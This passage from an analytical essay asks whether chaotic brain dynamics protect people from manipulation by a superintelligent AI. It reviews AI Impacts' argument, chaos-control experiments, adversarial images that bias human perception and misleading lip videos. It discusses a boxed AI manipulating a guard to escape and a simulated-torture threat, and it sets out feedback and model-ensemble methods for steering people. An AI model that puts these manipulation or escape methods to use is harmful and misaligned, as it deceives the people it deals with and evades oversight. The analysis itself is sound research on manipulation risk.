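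The third step is much weaker, because an attacker only needs to know which of two messages is more likely to work, not which spikes will occur. The attacker could run the copy many times from slightly different starting states, much as weather services run many forecasts, and count how often each message succeeds. For the difference in success rates to be three times its standard error, the attacker would need about 1,800 runs of each message if the two work 55 and 50 percent of the time, and about 20 runs of each if they work 90 and 50 percent of the time.

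AI Impacts anticipates part of this objection, pointing out that the possible behaviours may be too varied to sample usefully, or that the odds themselves may shift chaotically. Either could be true of some behaviour, but neither follows from the rapid growth of small errors. People's lasting habits and preferences suggest that many of the odds are fairly stable.

A stronger reason to discount copying the target's brain is that nobody knows how to do it. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that researchers had known the full wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and still had no simulation that behaved like the worm. An attacker could also rehearse more easily with a statistical model fitted to people's past choices, which does not have to reproduce any neurons. A message that has worked on a thousand people is reasonably likely to work on the next one. AI Impacts expects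 that the most effective manipulation would not rely on emulating the target.

AI Impacts also applies its argument to a threat in which an AI tells a person that it is simulating many copies of them in exactly this situation and will torture the copies unless the person obeys. The person might be one of the copies, so they have a reason to give in. AI Impacts is suspicious of this threat because it works only if the copies are good enough to leave the person unsure whether they are one. But a copy whose spikes diverge from the original's within a second could still believe that it was the original. Chaos is therefore a poor defence against the threat compared with doubt that anyone can build such a copy.

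### Sensitivity to the brain's state and sensitivity to the input

The fourth step runs together two kinds of sensitivity. Let a person's response be

y = F(s, u),

where s is the internal state of the brain when the input arrives and u is the input. Chaos makes the later state, and perhaps y, change a great deal when s changes slightly and u stays the same. An adversarial input depends on the reverse, a large change in y when u changes slightly and s stays the same.

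A system can have either kind of sensitivity without the other. An ordinary image classifier is sensitive only to its input. It keeps no memory of earlier images, so it has no state in which errors could grow. In a pan of boiling water, by contrast, the path of each bubble depends on minute details, but the temperature stays at the boiling point when the cook turns the burner slightly up or down.

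An attacker who cannot observe s needs an input that works across most of the states a person might be in. The linear readout shows how much this costs. Suppose a perturbation r changes the response by w · r, and the weights depend partly on the state:

w = w₀ + v(s).

The first part, w₀, is constant, and the second, v, varies from moment to moment and averages zero. If the attacker points r along w₀, the average change in the response is |w₀| × |r|, however large v is.

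If v is three times as long as w₀ and at right angles to it, then w is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, times as long as w₀, so the attacker gets about 32 percent of the effect available to someone who knew the exact state. For an image of 150,528 values, this is still more than 120 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

In this picture, unpredictability fully protects the brain from an attacker only if w₀ is zero, meaning that the inputs that work at one moment are unrelated to those that work at the next. For ordinary stimuli, w₀ is clearly not zero, since people recognise a friend's face whether they are tired or alert. Whether it is zero for very small perturbations is unknown. Finding out requires measuring their effect on people, since it can't be derived from chaos theory.

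### Forecasting one outcome and changing the odds

An attacker may be able to steer a brain without predicting what it will do, much as a cheat can bias a die without predicting any single throw. AI Impacts lists dice among the devices that use sensitivity to starting conditions to produce unpredictable numbers. But if a hidden weight raises the chance of a six from one in six to one in four, 600 throws will give about 150 sixes instead of 100.

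The weight in a loaded die works because it acts on every throw in the same direction. Jogging the table once also changes a result, but nobody can predict whether it will produce a six or prevent one. An influence that is always present, such as the order in which an app lists its options, acts on a person like the weight. A passing remark is more like the jog, unless the person remembers it.

A small change in the odds is little help to an attacker who needs a particular guard to open a particular door at midnight and can try only once. Success then depends on how much the guard's response is affected by things the attacker can neither see nor influence.

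### How small corrections can hold a chaotic system

An attacker who can watch and respond has a further option. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed adjustments can make a chaotic system settle into a regular cycle. They described the method for systems with several variables, but the logistic map, a one-line model often used to teach chaos, is enough to show how it works. It turns a number x into the next one by the rule

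x → r x (1 − x).

At r = 3.9 the sequence moves chaotically between about 0.10 and 0.98. One value, 1 − 1/r or about 0.744, is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule to it gives the same value back. A sequence that landed there exactly would stay, but in practice it would soon leave because small errors grow. The slope of the rule at the fixed point is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small error e becomes about −1.9e at the next step, nearly twice as large and on the other side of the fixed point.

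Now let a controller change r a little at each step. Raising r by a small amount d raises the next x by 0.744 × 0.256 × d, or about 0.19d. The next error is therefore roughly

−1.9e + 0.19d,

and choosing d = 10e cancels it to first order, leaving only terms of the size of e². Starting from an error of 0.01, the two cases go as follows:

| Step | Error without control | Error with control |
|---|---|---|
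| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | −0.0194 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0354 | −0.00001 |
| 3 | −0.0721 | smaller than 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.1167 | smaller than 0.000001 |
| 5 | −0.2749 | smaller than 0.000001 |

The first correction raises r from 3.9 to 4.0, the second lowers it by about 0.008 from its usual value, and the later ones are almost zero.

If r may move by no more than 0.1, the controller can act only when x is within 0.01 of the fixed point. Chaos helps because it eventually brings x that close without any intervention. If x spent equal time in every part of its range, the wait would average about 44 steps. Smaller permitted adjustments mean longer waits. For the two-variable system that Ott and colleagues simulated, their formula implies that halving the largest permitted adjustment makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long.

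The method needs three things. First, the controller must measure the state, though not very precisely. If it misreads x by 0.001 each time, its corrections leave an error of about 0.002, which does not build up. A forecaster who made the same error once, at the start, would lose track of the sequence after 10 to 15 steps. Control needs less precision than forecasting because each new measurement replaces the old one before the error grows much.

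The adjustment must also push the system in the direction in which errors grow. With several variables, errors grow in some directions and shrink in others, and an adjustment that acts only where they shrink accomplishes nothing. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more variables, but the controller must still track every direction in which errors grow.

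Finally, corrections must arrive before the error is too large to cancel. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, controlled systems at least as fast as the controller by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. Calculating further ahead amplifies measurement errors. In the logistic map, each step of delay multiplies the effect of an error by 1.9, so five steps multiply it by about 25.

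Ott and colleagues found that control persists under random noise too weak to push the system's state out of the region where corrections work. Occasional stronger noise sets off a burst of chaotic motion, which lasts until the state returns to that region and control resumes.

These conditions are looser than the ones AI Impacts sets. A correction can differ in kind from the disturbance, as when a driver uses the steering wheel to correct for a gust of wind. If a disturbance begins with a few molecules, the controller can wait until the disturbance is large enough to measure and then cancel its effect on the one variable that matters.

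AI Impacts is right that nobody could completely control a brain, since that would mean tracking billions of neurons and correcting each one through the person's eyes and ears. It also acknowledges that if averaging keeps molecular noise from affecting behaviour, the important uncertainty would come from the person's surroundings, which an outsider might be able to control.

Ott and colleagues saw chaos as an advantage for control. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and a controller can choose among many of them with small adjustments. In a system that already follows one stable cycle, small adjustments only alter that cycle slightly. Ott and colleagues speculated that brains may need chaos for this flexibility.

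### Attempts to control activity in brain tissue

Four years later, in *Controlling chaos in the brain*, Schiff, Jerger and colleagues (1994) tried the idea on neurons in slices of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a potassium-rich fluid, these neurons fire together in irregular bursts, a rough laboratory model of epilepsy. The researchers had no setting like r to adjust, so they used electrical pulses to trigger bursts at times that should move the sequence of intervals between bursts towards a fixed point. The bursts became more regular with this strategy and less regular with its opposite, which the researchers called anticontrol.

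Schiff and colleagues inferred chaos from the intervals between bursts, which repeatedly approached an apparent fixed point and then moved away from it at a growing rate. Christini and Collins (1995), in *Controlling Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control*, showed that this test can mislead. They simulated a single neuron that fires every 0.761 seconds when undisturbed and added random noise. The model was not chaotic and had no unstable fixed point of this kind, but its intervals passed the same test. When they shuffled the intervals into random order, the patterns of approach and departure appeared about as often, so the patterns had arisen by chance.

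Control also gave much the same results in the noisy neuron as in the slices, and in an even simpler model that just added random numbers to an average interval. In both models, it mainly removed the intervals longer than the target. Doctors get the same effect in the heart with demand pacing, in which a device delivers a pulse whenever the next beat is late, and this requires no theory of chaos. Christini and Collins concluded that the slices might not have been chaotic, and that the control method works on a wider range of systems than its inventors had assumed, including noisy ones.

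Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control*, repeated the attempt with improved methods and recorded which bursts they had triggered. They first tested their program on a simple chaotic equation, which it could control with one pulse every 9 steps, or one every 18 when it kept updating its estimate of the fixed point. The slices were much harder to control. When the researchers tolerated only very small deviations, the program triggered nearly every burst, which amounted to demand pacing. With updating, the slices sometimes settled into a regular pattern, but only for about 6 to 12 bursts.

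To test whether the fixed points were real, the researchers used pulses to set the intervals to 102 estimated fixed points and, for comparison, to arbitrary values nearby. The next natural intervals differed from the fixed points by a median of 0.258 seconds and from the arbitrary values by 0.404 seconds. This suggests that the intervals have some predictable structure despite the noise. However, the difference was clear only when the arbitrary interval was shorter than the fixed point, and tissue fatigue from the faster pulses could explain part of the difference.

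Slutzky and colleagues blamed noise and slow drift for the poor control. They also suggested that the more striking results from 1994 might have come from almost constant stimulation, since that study had not separated triggered bursts from natural ones. The experiments therefore do not show that anyone has controlled chaos in brain tissue.

They do show that feedback can change the rhythm of neurons without a long-range forecast. In *Adaptive Electric Field Control of Epileptic Seizures*, Gluckman, Nguyen and colleagues (2001) used a simpler rule on hippocampal slices. They recorded the slices' activity continuously and adjusted an electric field in proportion to it, which appeared to give lasting reductions in seizure-like events.

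All these researchers worked directly on the tissue, and in the burst experiments they had to track only the time between bursts. Someone trying to influence a healthy person through a screen has no direct access to neurons, but can record the person's clicks, answers and purchases. To steer behaviour, they need to keep up only with changes in behaviour, which are often far slower than changes in spikes. Some experiments on human choice work this way, with a program that sets each reward after recording the previous choice.

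### The pinball dispute and other replies

The sharpest disagreement about the AI Impacts argument concerns pinball. In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that because nobody can forecast a dozen bounces, nobody can plan a consistently good strategy, which limits how skilled a player can become. Critics replied that predicting a ball and playing well are different abilities. Experts catch the ball on a flipper (a paddle at the bottom of the machine) and send it up a familiar ramp that returns it to the flippers. According to one critic, they can keep a ball in play for days.

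Heninger describes this technique in the post and says that experts avoid the chaotic parts of the board. The critics are right that this description undermines the conclusion. The limit on forecasting applies while the ball is left to bounce between the posts, so it does not stop a player who regains control every few seconds. Someone who talks to a person repeatedly is in a similar position, because each answer is a chance to start again from a known point.

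Critics also argued that speed, strength and good prediction can partly replace one another. Fusion reactors hold turbulent plasma in place with controllers that are fast but not especially sophisticated. A pendulum will balance upside down without any measurement if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. These examples show that chaos does not always prevent control. They are weaker evidence about people, because a person can cut off the input by putting down the phone, whereas an engineer can attach magnets and motors directly to a machine.

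A broader objection is that if chaos made planning useless for a superintelligence, it would make planning useless for humans too, yet people build bridges and run companies. Defending the argument would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth using. The objection refutes the claim that chaos puts a low general limit on what intelligence can achieve, but not the narrower claim that nobody can forecast a brain's exact response. AI Impacts itself rejects the idea that humans with modest AI tools could match a superintelligence.

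An unpredictable system can be equally sensitive at every point, so a controller can't always succeed by avoiding the sensitive points. For example, a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part turns 0.3 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.2. It doubles every small error wherever the number is. One argument that unpredictable systems can be steered therefore goes too far, because it rests on the false assumption that a system that is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive at others.

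Another reply is that people manipulate each other all the time, so chaos cannot be much protection. This is correct about familiar methods such as flattery and fraud, but it leaves open whether computed inputs could achieve more. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing by humans as a rough guide to how far manipulation can go, but said in 2023 that it had not yet done so.

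One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if chaos forces a manipulator to keep making corrections, then losing contact should end the influence, and a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear someone's mind. That would work for an effect that exists only in the brain's ongoing activity, but it would not undo a false memory, a gambling habit or a signed contract.

### What chaos rules out and what it leaves possible

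Chaos rules out plans that depend on the exact course of brain activity for more than a second or so. Nobody can choose a sentence today to produce a particular pattern of spikes next week, or run a copy of a person and expect its thoughts to match the original's for an hour. The boxed AI's plan fails for the same reason if every step is fixed in advance and each depends on an unmeasured detail of the one before.

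A plan with many steps can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works 90 percent of the time. If the attacker chooses every step in advance, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time. If the attacker can see each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, the overall chance rises to about 90 percent. Feedback therefore makes up for most of the unpredictability, as long as a failed attempt does no harm.

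Once a person has noticed a clumsy attempt at manipulation, a second try often has much worse odds. Unpredictability therefore protects people best when failures are visible and set the manipulator back. It offers little protection against someone who shows a slightly biased page to a million visitors, because the visitors who don't respond rarely notice the bias, and each failure hardly sets the manipulator back.

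Chaos also hinders attacks that depend on the brain's exact state at one instant, since the attacker would have to measure that state and act within a fraction of a second. An input that has a similar effect across many brain states doesn't need such timing. Chaos also does little to prevent momentary misperceptions or to weaken threats, bribes and lies, which work through beliefs and desires that last far longer than any pattern of neural spikes.

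## Images and sounds altered to change what people perceive

Researchers have tested whether very small changes to a picture push people's perception in a consistent direction, a question chaos theory cannot settle. They compute changes designed to fool image classifiers, show the altered pictures to people and count their answers.

### Computing a perturbation for human viewers

A perturbation that fools one network may depend on a quirk of that network that people are unlikely to share. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) by attacking ten networks at once. Veerabadran and colleagues used six in their main experiments. The program averages the raw scores that the networks give each category. A change that raises the score for "dog" in only one network adds little to the average, so the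 search tends to find changes that work on most of them.

The search then works as it does against a single network, taking small gradient steps that keep every pixel value within a limit, ε, of the original. The networks distinguish a thousand fine classes, including 120 dog breeds, so the researchers merged the classes into familiar categories such as "dog" and "bottle".

Both teams also adapted the search to human eyes, which see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. They put a layer in front of each network that blurs the image more towards its edges, so that changes the eye would miss no longer help the attack. Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a strong benefit from this layer. They also rotated, shifted and resized the picture at random during the search, so that the perturbation would still work on different screens and from different distances.

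Before testing people, Elsayed and colleagues tried their images on two networks that had not been used to create them. The attacks succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the categories and the condition. When the researchers flipped the perturbations upside down before adding them to the same pictures, the networks' answers changed on fewer than 1.5 percent of images. A flipped perturbation has the same size and texture as the original but no longer lines up with the picture, which makes it a good control for experiments on people.

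### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues showed their pictures to 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons to choose within a pair: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation was visible with ε at 32 levels out of 255, but someone with time to look would normally still name the original subject.

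The display was short so that people would make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a small additional influence could then show up in the error rate. It was also meant to leave the brain little time to use its many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lacked.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation lined up with the picture than when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose paper includes the same 38 people as its first experiment, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The perturbation may have covered important parts of the cat that its flipped version left visible, so the extra mistakes don't prove that the cat looked like a dog. In a version of the cat and dog test with about 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5 percent with the perturbation and 8.9 percent with the control, so covering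 may explain some of the effect.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence that perturbations can steer people towards a particular answer. Elsayed and colleagues took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards either "cat" or "dog", and offered only those two answers. If the perturbation only hid parts of the aeroplane, people would have no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other. But they chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three pairs of categories. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. This condition used a slightly larger perturbation (ε = 40).

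### Choosing between two versions of one picture

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit to test whether the effect depends on haste. They showed two altered versions of the same picture side by side until the viewer chose one, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions plainly showed the same subject, so only the perturbations could influence the choice, and they could do so without making viewers mistake the subject for something else.

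The researchers ran three experiments of this kind online, with perturbation sizes (ε) from 2 to 16. The table describes them, using a cat as the example. The last column gives the bias above the 50 percent expected by chance, averaged over all sizes.

| The two versions | People | Bias towards the networks' answer (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| a cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
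| another subject pushed towards "cat", and the same subject with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| another subject pushed towards "cat", and the same subject pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each design rules out an explanation that another leaves open. In the experiment with a real cat, the perturbation might have made the cat more cat-like by sharpening it. The flipped control matches the perturbations in size, but people could still have picked whichever version looked more distorted. In the cat and truck experiment, the researchers showed the same pairs of pictures but asked about cats in some blocks of trials and about trucks in others. The answers changed with the question, which a general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures cannot explain. However, people may interpret the question differently when asked which of two omelettes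 looks more like a cat.

The bias appeared even at ε = 2, where no pixel value changes by more than 2 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. At this limit, people in the cat and truck design gave the networks' answer on 52 percent of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to find the perturbations gave it on 85.3 percent. Some small perturbations therefore shift many people's answers in the same direction, which chaos might have prevented, but their effect on people is very weak.

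An effect this small can be detected only by averaging the results of many people. Each person judged 96 pairs, or 24 for each size of perturbation if the trials were evenly divided. Chance alone would make one person's score on 24 pairs vary by about 10 percentage points, five times the effect. In the average over all 389 people, the chance variation falls to about half a point.

The design also makes people unusually easy to influence, because someone comparing two nearly identical pictures is undecided, and a small influence has the most effect when a decision is close. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an influence that raises how often people choose one picture from 50 to 52 percent would raise an error rate of 0.10 percent only to about 0.12 percent. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, the participants made relatively few errors even at ε =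 16.

The type of network mattered somewhat. The researchers compared convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbouring patches, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. In separate tests, perturbations from convolutional networks produced a bias of 1.5 points and those from self-attention networks 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But when 396 people saw the two versions side by side, they clearly preferred the self-attention version as an example of the target. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people were more likely to choose the version with stronger edges.

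Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak bias could matter if a program applied it to a very large number of pictures. Their experiments covered only categories such as cats, bottles and trucks, so they leave open whether a similar perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy, which would be far more useful to a manipulator than a bias toward one of those categories.

### Larger effects from robust models

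Changing the network that guided the search produced much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary network with versions of the same design trained on adversarial examples. Many of the tiny patterns that fool ordinary networks have little effect on these robust models, so an attack on them has to make more meaningful changes to the image.

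The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The main tests altered pictures by an L2 distance of at most 30. The typical distance between two natural photographs of the same format is about 130, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people can still recognize pictures after random changes of up to 30.

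Untargeted perturbations made with the best robust model at a budget of 30 led people to name a category other than the original in about 90 percent of reports. Random guessing among the nine options would miss the original 89 percent of the time, so the original subject had almost no influence left on the answers. When the perturbations were targeted, people named the researchers' chosen category about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at the same budget. Gaziv and colleagues corrected these rates for careless answers, which they estimated from trials with plain circles and triangles.

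These effects are much larger than those of Veerabadran and colleagues mainly because of the network that guided the changes, not the size of the changes. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, an L2 length of 30 changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255. That is only slightly more than the 16 levels in Veerabadran and colleagues' largest perturbations, and less than the 32 that Elsayed and colleagues used. An L2 budget does let the attacker concentrate the change on a few important places, and the tasks also differed, but changes guided by the ordinary network failed with the same L2 budget.

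Simple blending does not explain the result either. The researchers also moved each picture towards a random photograph of the target category, as far as the limit on changes allowed, which was less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs. People then reported the target no more often than at baseline. Changes of the same size made with the robust model were much more effective.

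The method also worked on images that the researchers had not used to train the networks. It reached the chosen category 51 percent of the time with pictures of the same animals from another source, 55 percent with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70 percent when starting from pure noise. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted effect, so haste cannot be the main cause, although even 800 milliseconds is short compared with the time people can spend looking at a picture.

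Gaziv and colleagues trained models to withstand L2 perturbations of 1, 3 and 10, and the model trained at 3 was the best guide for altering images to change what people see. With a perturbation budget of only 9, equal to changing every pixel value by about 6 levels, its alterations led people to name the target category in about 10 percent of trials. The model trained at 10 was more robust but needed a slightly larger budget for the same effect, and the model trained at 1 was much less useful.

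People were still harder to fool than the models. Disrupting their perception typically took about twice the perturbation needed to disrupt a second robust model of the same type to the same extent. Brain scans also suggest that robust training brings a network closer to human vision. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), perturbations from robust models followed directions of response found in the brain, while those from standard models did not.

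### Fooling the viewer or redrawing the picture

When most viewers report a dog in an altered picture of a frog, they may be right that it now shows a dog. Painting a dog over the frog would also make people report a dog, and nobody would call that an attack on the visual system.

Elsayed and colleagues argue that an adversarial image must cause a mistake, but need not differ from human judgement or be invisible to people. If the definition required either, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original picture, and they assume that a small perturbation cannot change what the picture shows. This assumption is reasonable in their experiment, because people who have time to look usually identify the same pictures correctly.

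Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, objected that some of the altered pictures look like a mixture of the original and the target category, so a viewer who calls one of these pictures a dog has not experienced an illusion.

The objection applies even more to the pictures made by Gaziv and colleagues, since most viewers stopped reporting the original subject. The limit on how much each picture could be altered doesn't settle the matter, because an artist can also turn one animal into another with a few strokes. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed at two categories at once, the image combined recognisable features of both animals. This suggests that perturbations made with robust models work largely by adding parts of the new object to the old picture. The best test would be to let people study each picture for as long as they like and ask what it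 shows. If they still answered "dog", they would be correct, because the perturbation would have changed the picture's content.

The risk of manipulation depends on what false belief the viewer forms. A person who sees a dog drawn into a photograph of a frog may wrongly conclude that a dog was in front of the camera. Every retouched photograph carries this danger, which does not require a weakness in human vision. The subtler perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues come closer to hidden influence, because the subject of the picture stays the same and the viewer may take the change for ordinary image noise. In these experiments, hidden changes had weak effects, and the strong effects came from changes that people could probably see. The 10 percent effect at a perturbation budget of 9 lies between the two, and whether people notice that change when they have more time is worth testing.

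### Guessing what a machine would answer

A related dispute concerns images that look like nonsense to people but that a network assigns to a category with high confidence. If people can guess the category, human and machine vision may share more than the machine's errors suggest. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can do this in eight experiments, most of which began with about 200 people. In most of the experiments, participants learned that a machine had labelled each image and had to guess the label.

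In the first experiment, people saw 48 abstract patterns and chose between the machine's label and a label drawn at random from the other images. They picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of them did better than chance. Even when people weren't trying to think like a machine, and Zhou and Firestone simply asked "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels, 90 percent agreed with the machine more often than chance.

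Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. The number of people who beat chance does not show by how much they beat it. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that method, about 45 percent of blindfolded people would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which a person chose the machine's label:

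| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| machine's label or a random one | 74 percent | 50 percent |
| machine's first or second choice | 62 percent | 50 percent |
| one of 48 labels | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| matching a label to one of 8 images like television static | 29 percent | 12.5 percent |
| guessing how a machine misread a digit | 16 percent | 11 percent |
| altered three-dimensional objects, two labels | 60 percent | 50 percent |

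In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people agreed with the machine's labels on at least half of the images. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns that looked like the object named by the label, such as one resembling a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes. One pattern, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. They offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might include such a curve. Across ten images, people chose the network's label 28.5 percent of the time when given alternatives like these, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance, and 49.8 percent of the time when given random alternatives. The network had chosen its label from a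 thousand options with more than 99 percent confidence.

Both papers are partly right. Nearly everyone's impressions of the images overlap a little with the network's labels, but those impressions rarely identify one object. Zhou and Firestone themselves suggest that the images look like a bagel or a pinwheel without appearing to be one, just as a cloud can look like a dog. Networks cannot make that distinction because they must assign a label. An attacker could use such an impression to influence a choice between a few options, but probably not to make people see an object that isn't there.

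Zhou and Firestone also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture that people should tend to see a resemblance to a perturbation's target if the perturbation is visible, keeps working when the image changes slightly, transfers between systems and fools a system that recognises objects as accurately as people do. The robust-model results of Gaziv and colleagues fit this idea. Dujmović and colleagues found evidence against part of it, because agreement among networks was not enough to predict what people saw. They used 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. People choosing among four labels picked the networks' label less often than chance when the other three were close alternatives.

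### Images fitted to particular people

Most experiments of this kind are designed to find an alteration that works on everyone, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for images that different people see differently. They generated handwritten digits with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a realistic image step by step. At each step they adjusted the image so that one classifier would label it, for example, a 3 and another would label it a 7, or so that a single classifier's output would be ambiguous. The diffusion model kept the result looking like something a person might have written.

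After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 of these images. For nearly 80 percent of the images, at least 80 percent of the answers were one or both of the two intended digits. Training classifiers on everyone's answers made their predictions for the ambiguous digits about 20 percentage points more accurate. Further training on each person's own answers added about 5 points and improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

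In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to make two people give different answers to the same image. Eighteen people each judged about 500 digits in the laboratory, and the researchers fitted a classifier to each person's answers. For every pair, they generated about 180 new images that the two people's classifiers labeled as different digits. Compared with the first round, the share of images on which the pair gave the two intended digits, regardless of who gave which, rose by about 3 percentage points. Among those images, the share on which each person gave the digit intended for them rose by about 12 percentage points.

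The gain is modest, and the digits were ambiguous from the start. Still, a few hundred answers were enough to learn something useful about how one person will read an unclear image. An attacker with a model of each person could exploit the differences between people, which otherwise limit how well a single picture works on a crowd. Companies that record millions of choices already have much more data per person than this experiment used, though not usually about perception.

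### Where a model misleads the attacker

All these methods depend on a model used in place of the viewer. An automatic search exploits whatever makes the model respond, including its errors. If the model treats some odd texture as strong evidence of a lion, the search will tend to find that texture, whether or not people see a lion in it.

Reznik and colleagues deliberately searched for such errors in four leading robust models. They used an image generator controlled by 130 numbers, which they varied until two models confidently named different objects. The generator produced new images full of object-like shapes, rather than photographs with small perturbations. Sixty people then chose between the two models' answers for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

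On the images made to expose its failures, each model predicted people's choices only at chance level, while the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time. The models did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way, or on answers people were certain of.

The design forced the average over the four models to be 50 percent, because every image set two models against each other and a person's choice could agree with only one. The informative result is that none of the four stood out. If one model had classified the images as people do, it would have scored about 86 percent and the others correspondingly less.

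Images aimed at other models give a fairer estimate of how well a robust model predicts people. On those images, the four models agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average. Two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Models that resisted attacks better were not noticeably better at predicting people.

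These results are compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' success. A search that starts from a real photograph and makes limited changes stays in a region where a model's robust training still gives some guide to which changes matter. Reznik and colleagues' images lay outside that region, and their search favoured images on which models disagreed, so at least one model was wrong. An attacker would not look for such images, but could reach one accidentally by searching too far with a single model. The model's high confidence would then be no evidence that the image will work on people.

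An attacker has several ways around this problem. Searching against many different models removes some of their individual errors, although shared errors remain, as the images of Dujmović and colleagues show. Keeping the changes small also helps, but it weakens the effect. The most reliable method is to test the candidates on people. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the majority view of nine strangers predicted the next person's response much better than any robust model did. A model can therefore generate thousands of candidates, and a small panel can pick out the few that work. The need for a panel makes an attack harder to prepare in secret, but it is no obstacle to anyone who already shows pictures to large numbers of people and records their responses.

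### Speech that listeners mishear

People use their eyes to understand speech, and experiments on hearing can exploit this. In the McGurk effect, a video of a speaker's lips changes the sound a listener hears. If the sound is "baa" but the lips form "vaa", many people hear "vaa" or "gaa", even when they know about the trick. Guan and Valiant studied how much ordinary speech is susceptible to this effect. They left the sound untouched and replaced the video with one of the same speaker mouthing something else.

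The researchers first tested combinations of sounds and lip movements on ten people. Vowels were hard to confuse, but ten consonants were vulnerable. The researchers then sampled 200 common words from a collection of novels, weighted by frequency, and 147 of them contained a vulnerable consonant. Twenty new listeners heard half of those 147 words with the misleading video and half without any video. They misheard 10.0 percent of the words without video and 24.8 percent with it. If the video has no effect on the other 53 words, it adds about 11 percentage points of errors over the whole sample.

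Context did not remove the effect. Guan and Valiant tested about 1,200 people online with 32 short sentences from *Little Women*. The error rate was 13.4 percent with the original video and 32.8 percent with the misleading one. The researchers had chosen sentences they expected to be vulnerable, so these figures do not describe speech in general.

An attacker can also predict which words are vulnerable. A simple statistical model based only on a word's consonants and their positions made predictions that correlated at 0.57 with the measured effect on words not used to build it. For words where the model predicted that errors would rise by more than 30 points, the average rise was 50 points. Predictions for sentences were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.33.

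Guan and Valiant acknowledge that this is not strictly equivalent to an adversarial example. A video with the wrong lip movements is not a tiny change to a normal one, and it makes sense for lip movements to influence what people hear, since they are usually good evidence of what someone is saying. An attacker also has little control over what people hear instead. For the sentence "I can't bear saints", one person heard "I can't wear skates" and another heard "I can't spare sink".

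Guan and Valiant also report making several new recordings like "Yanny or Laurel", an ambiguous clip that some people hear as "Yanny" and others as "Laurel". Being able to make such a clip does not by itself let someone control which word each listener hears.

The misleading video is better suited to causing confusion. Guan and Valiant give the example of someone who controls a screen within sight of people listening to a public announcement or to instructions for an emergency crew. A misheard instruction could do enough harm, so that person would not need to make anyone hear a particular word. The listeners could escape the effect by looking away from the screen.

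## Images and sentences designed to drive chosen brain activity

The experiments on altered pictures and sounds inferred what happened in the brain from people's answers. Neuroscientists can also record the brain's response and design a stimulus to produce a response they have chosen. They do this mostly to test models of the brain, but someone who wanted to influence a person could in principle use the same method. It has four steps:

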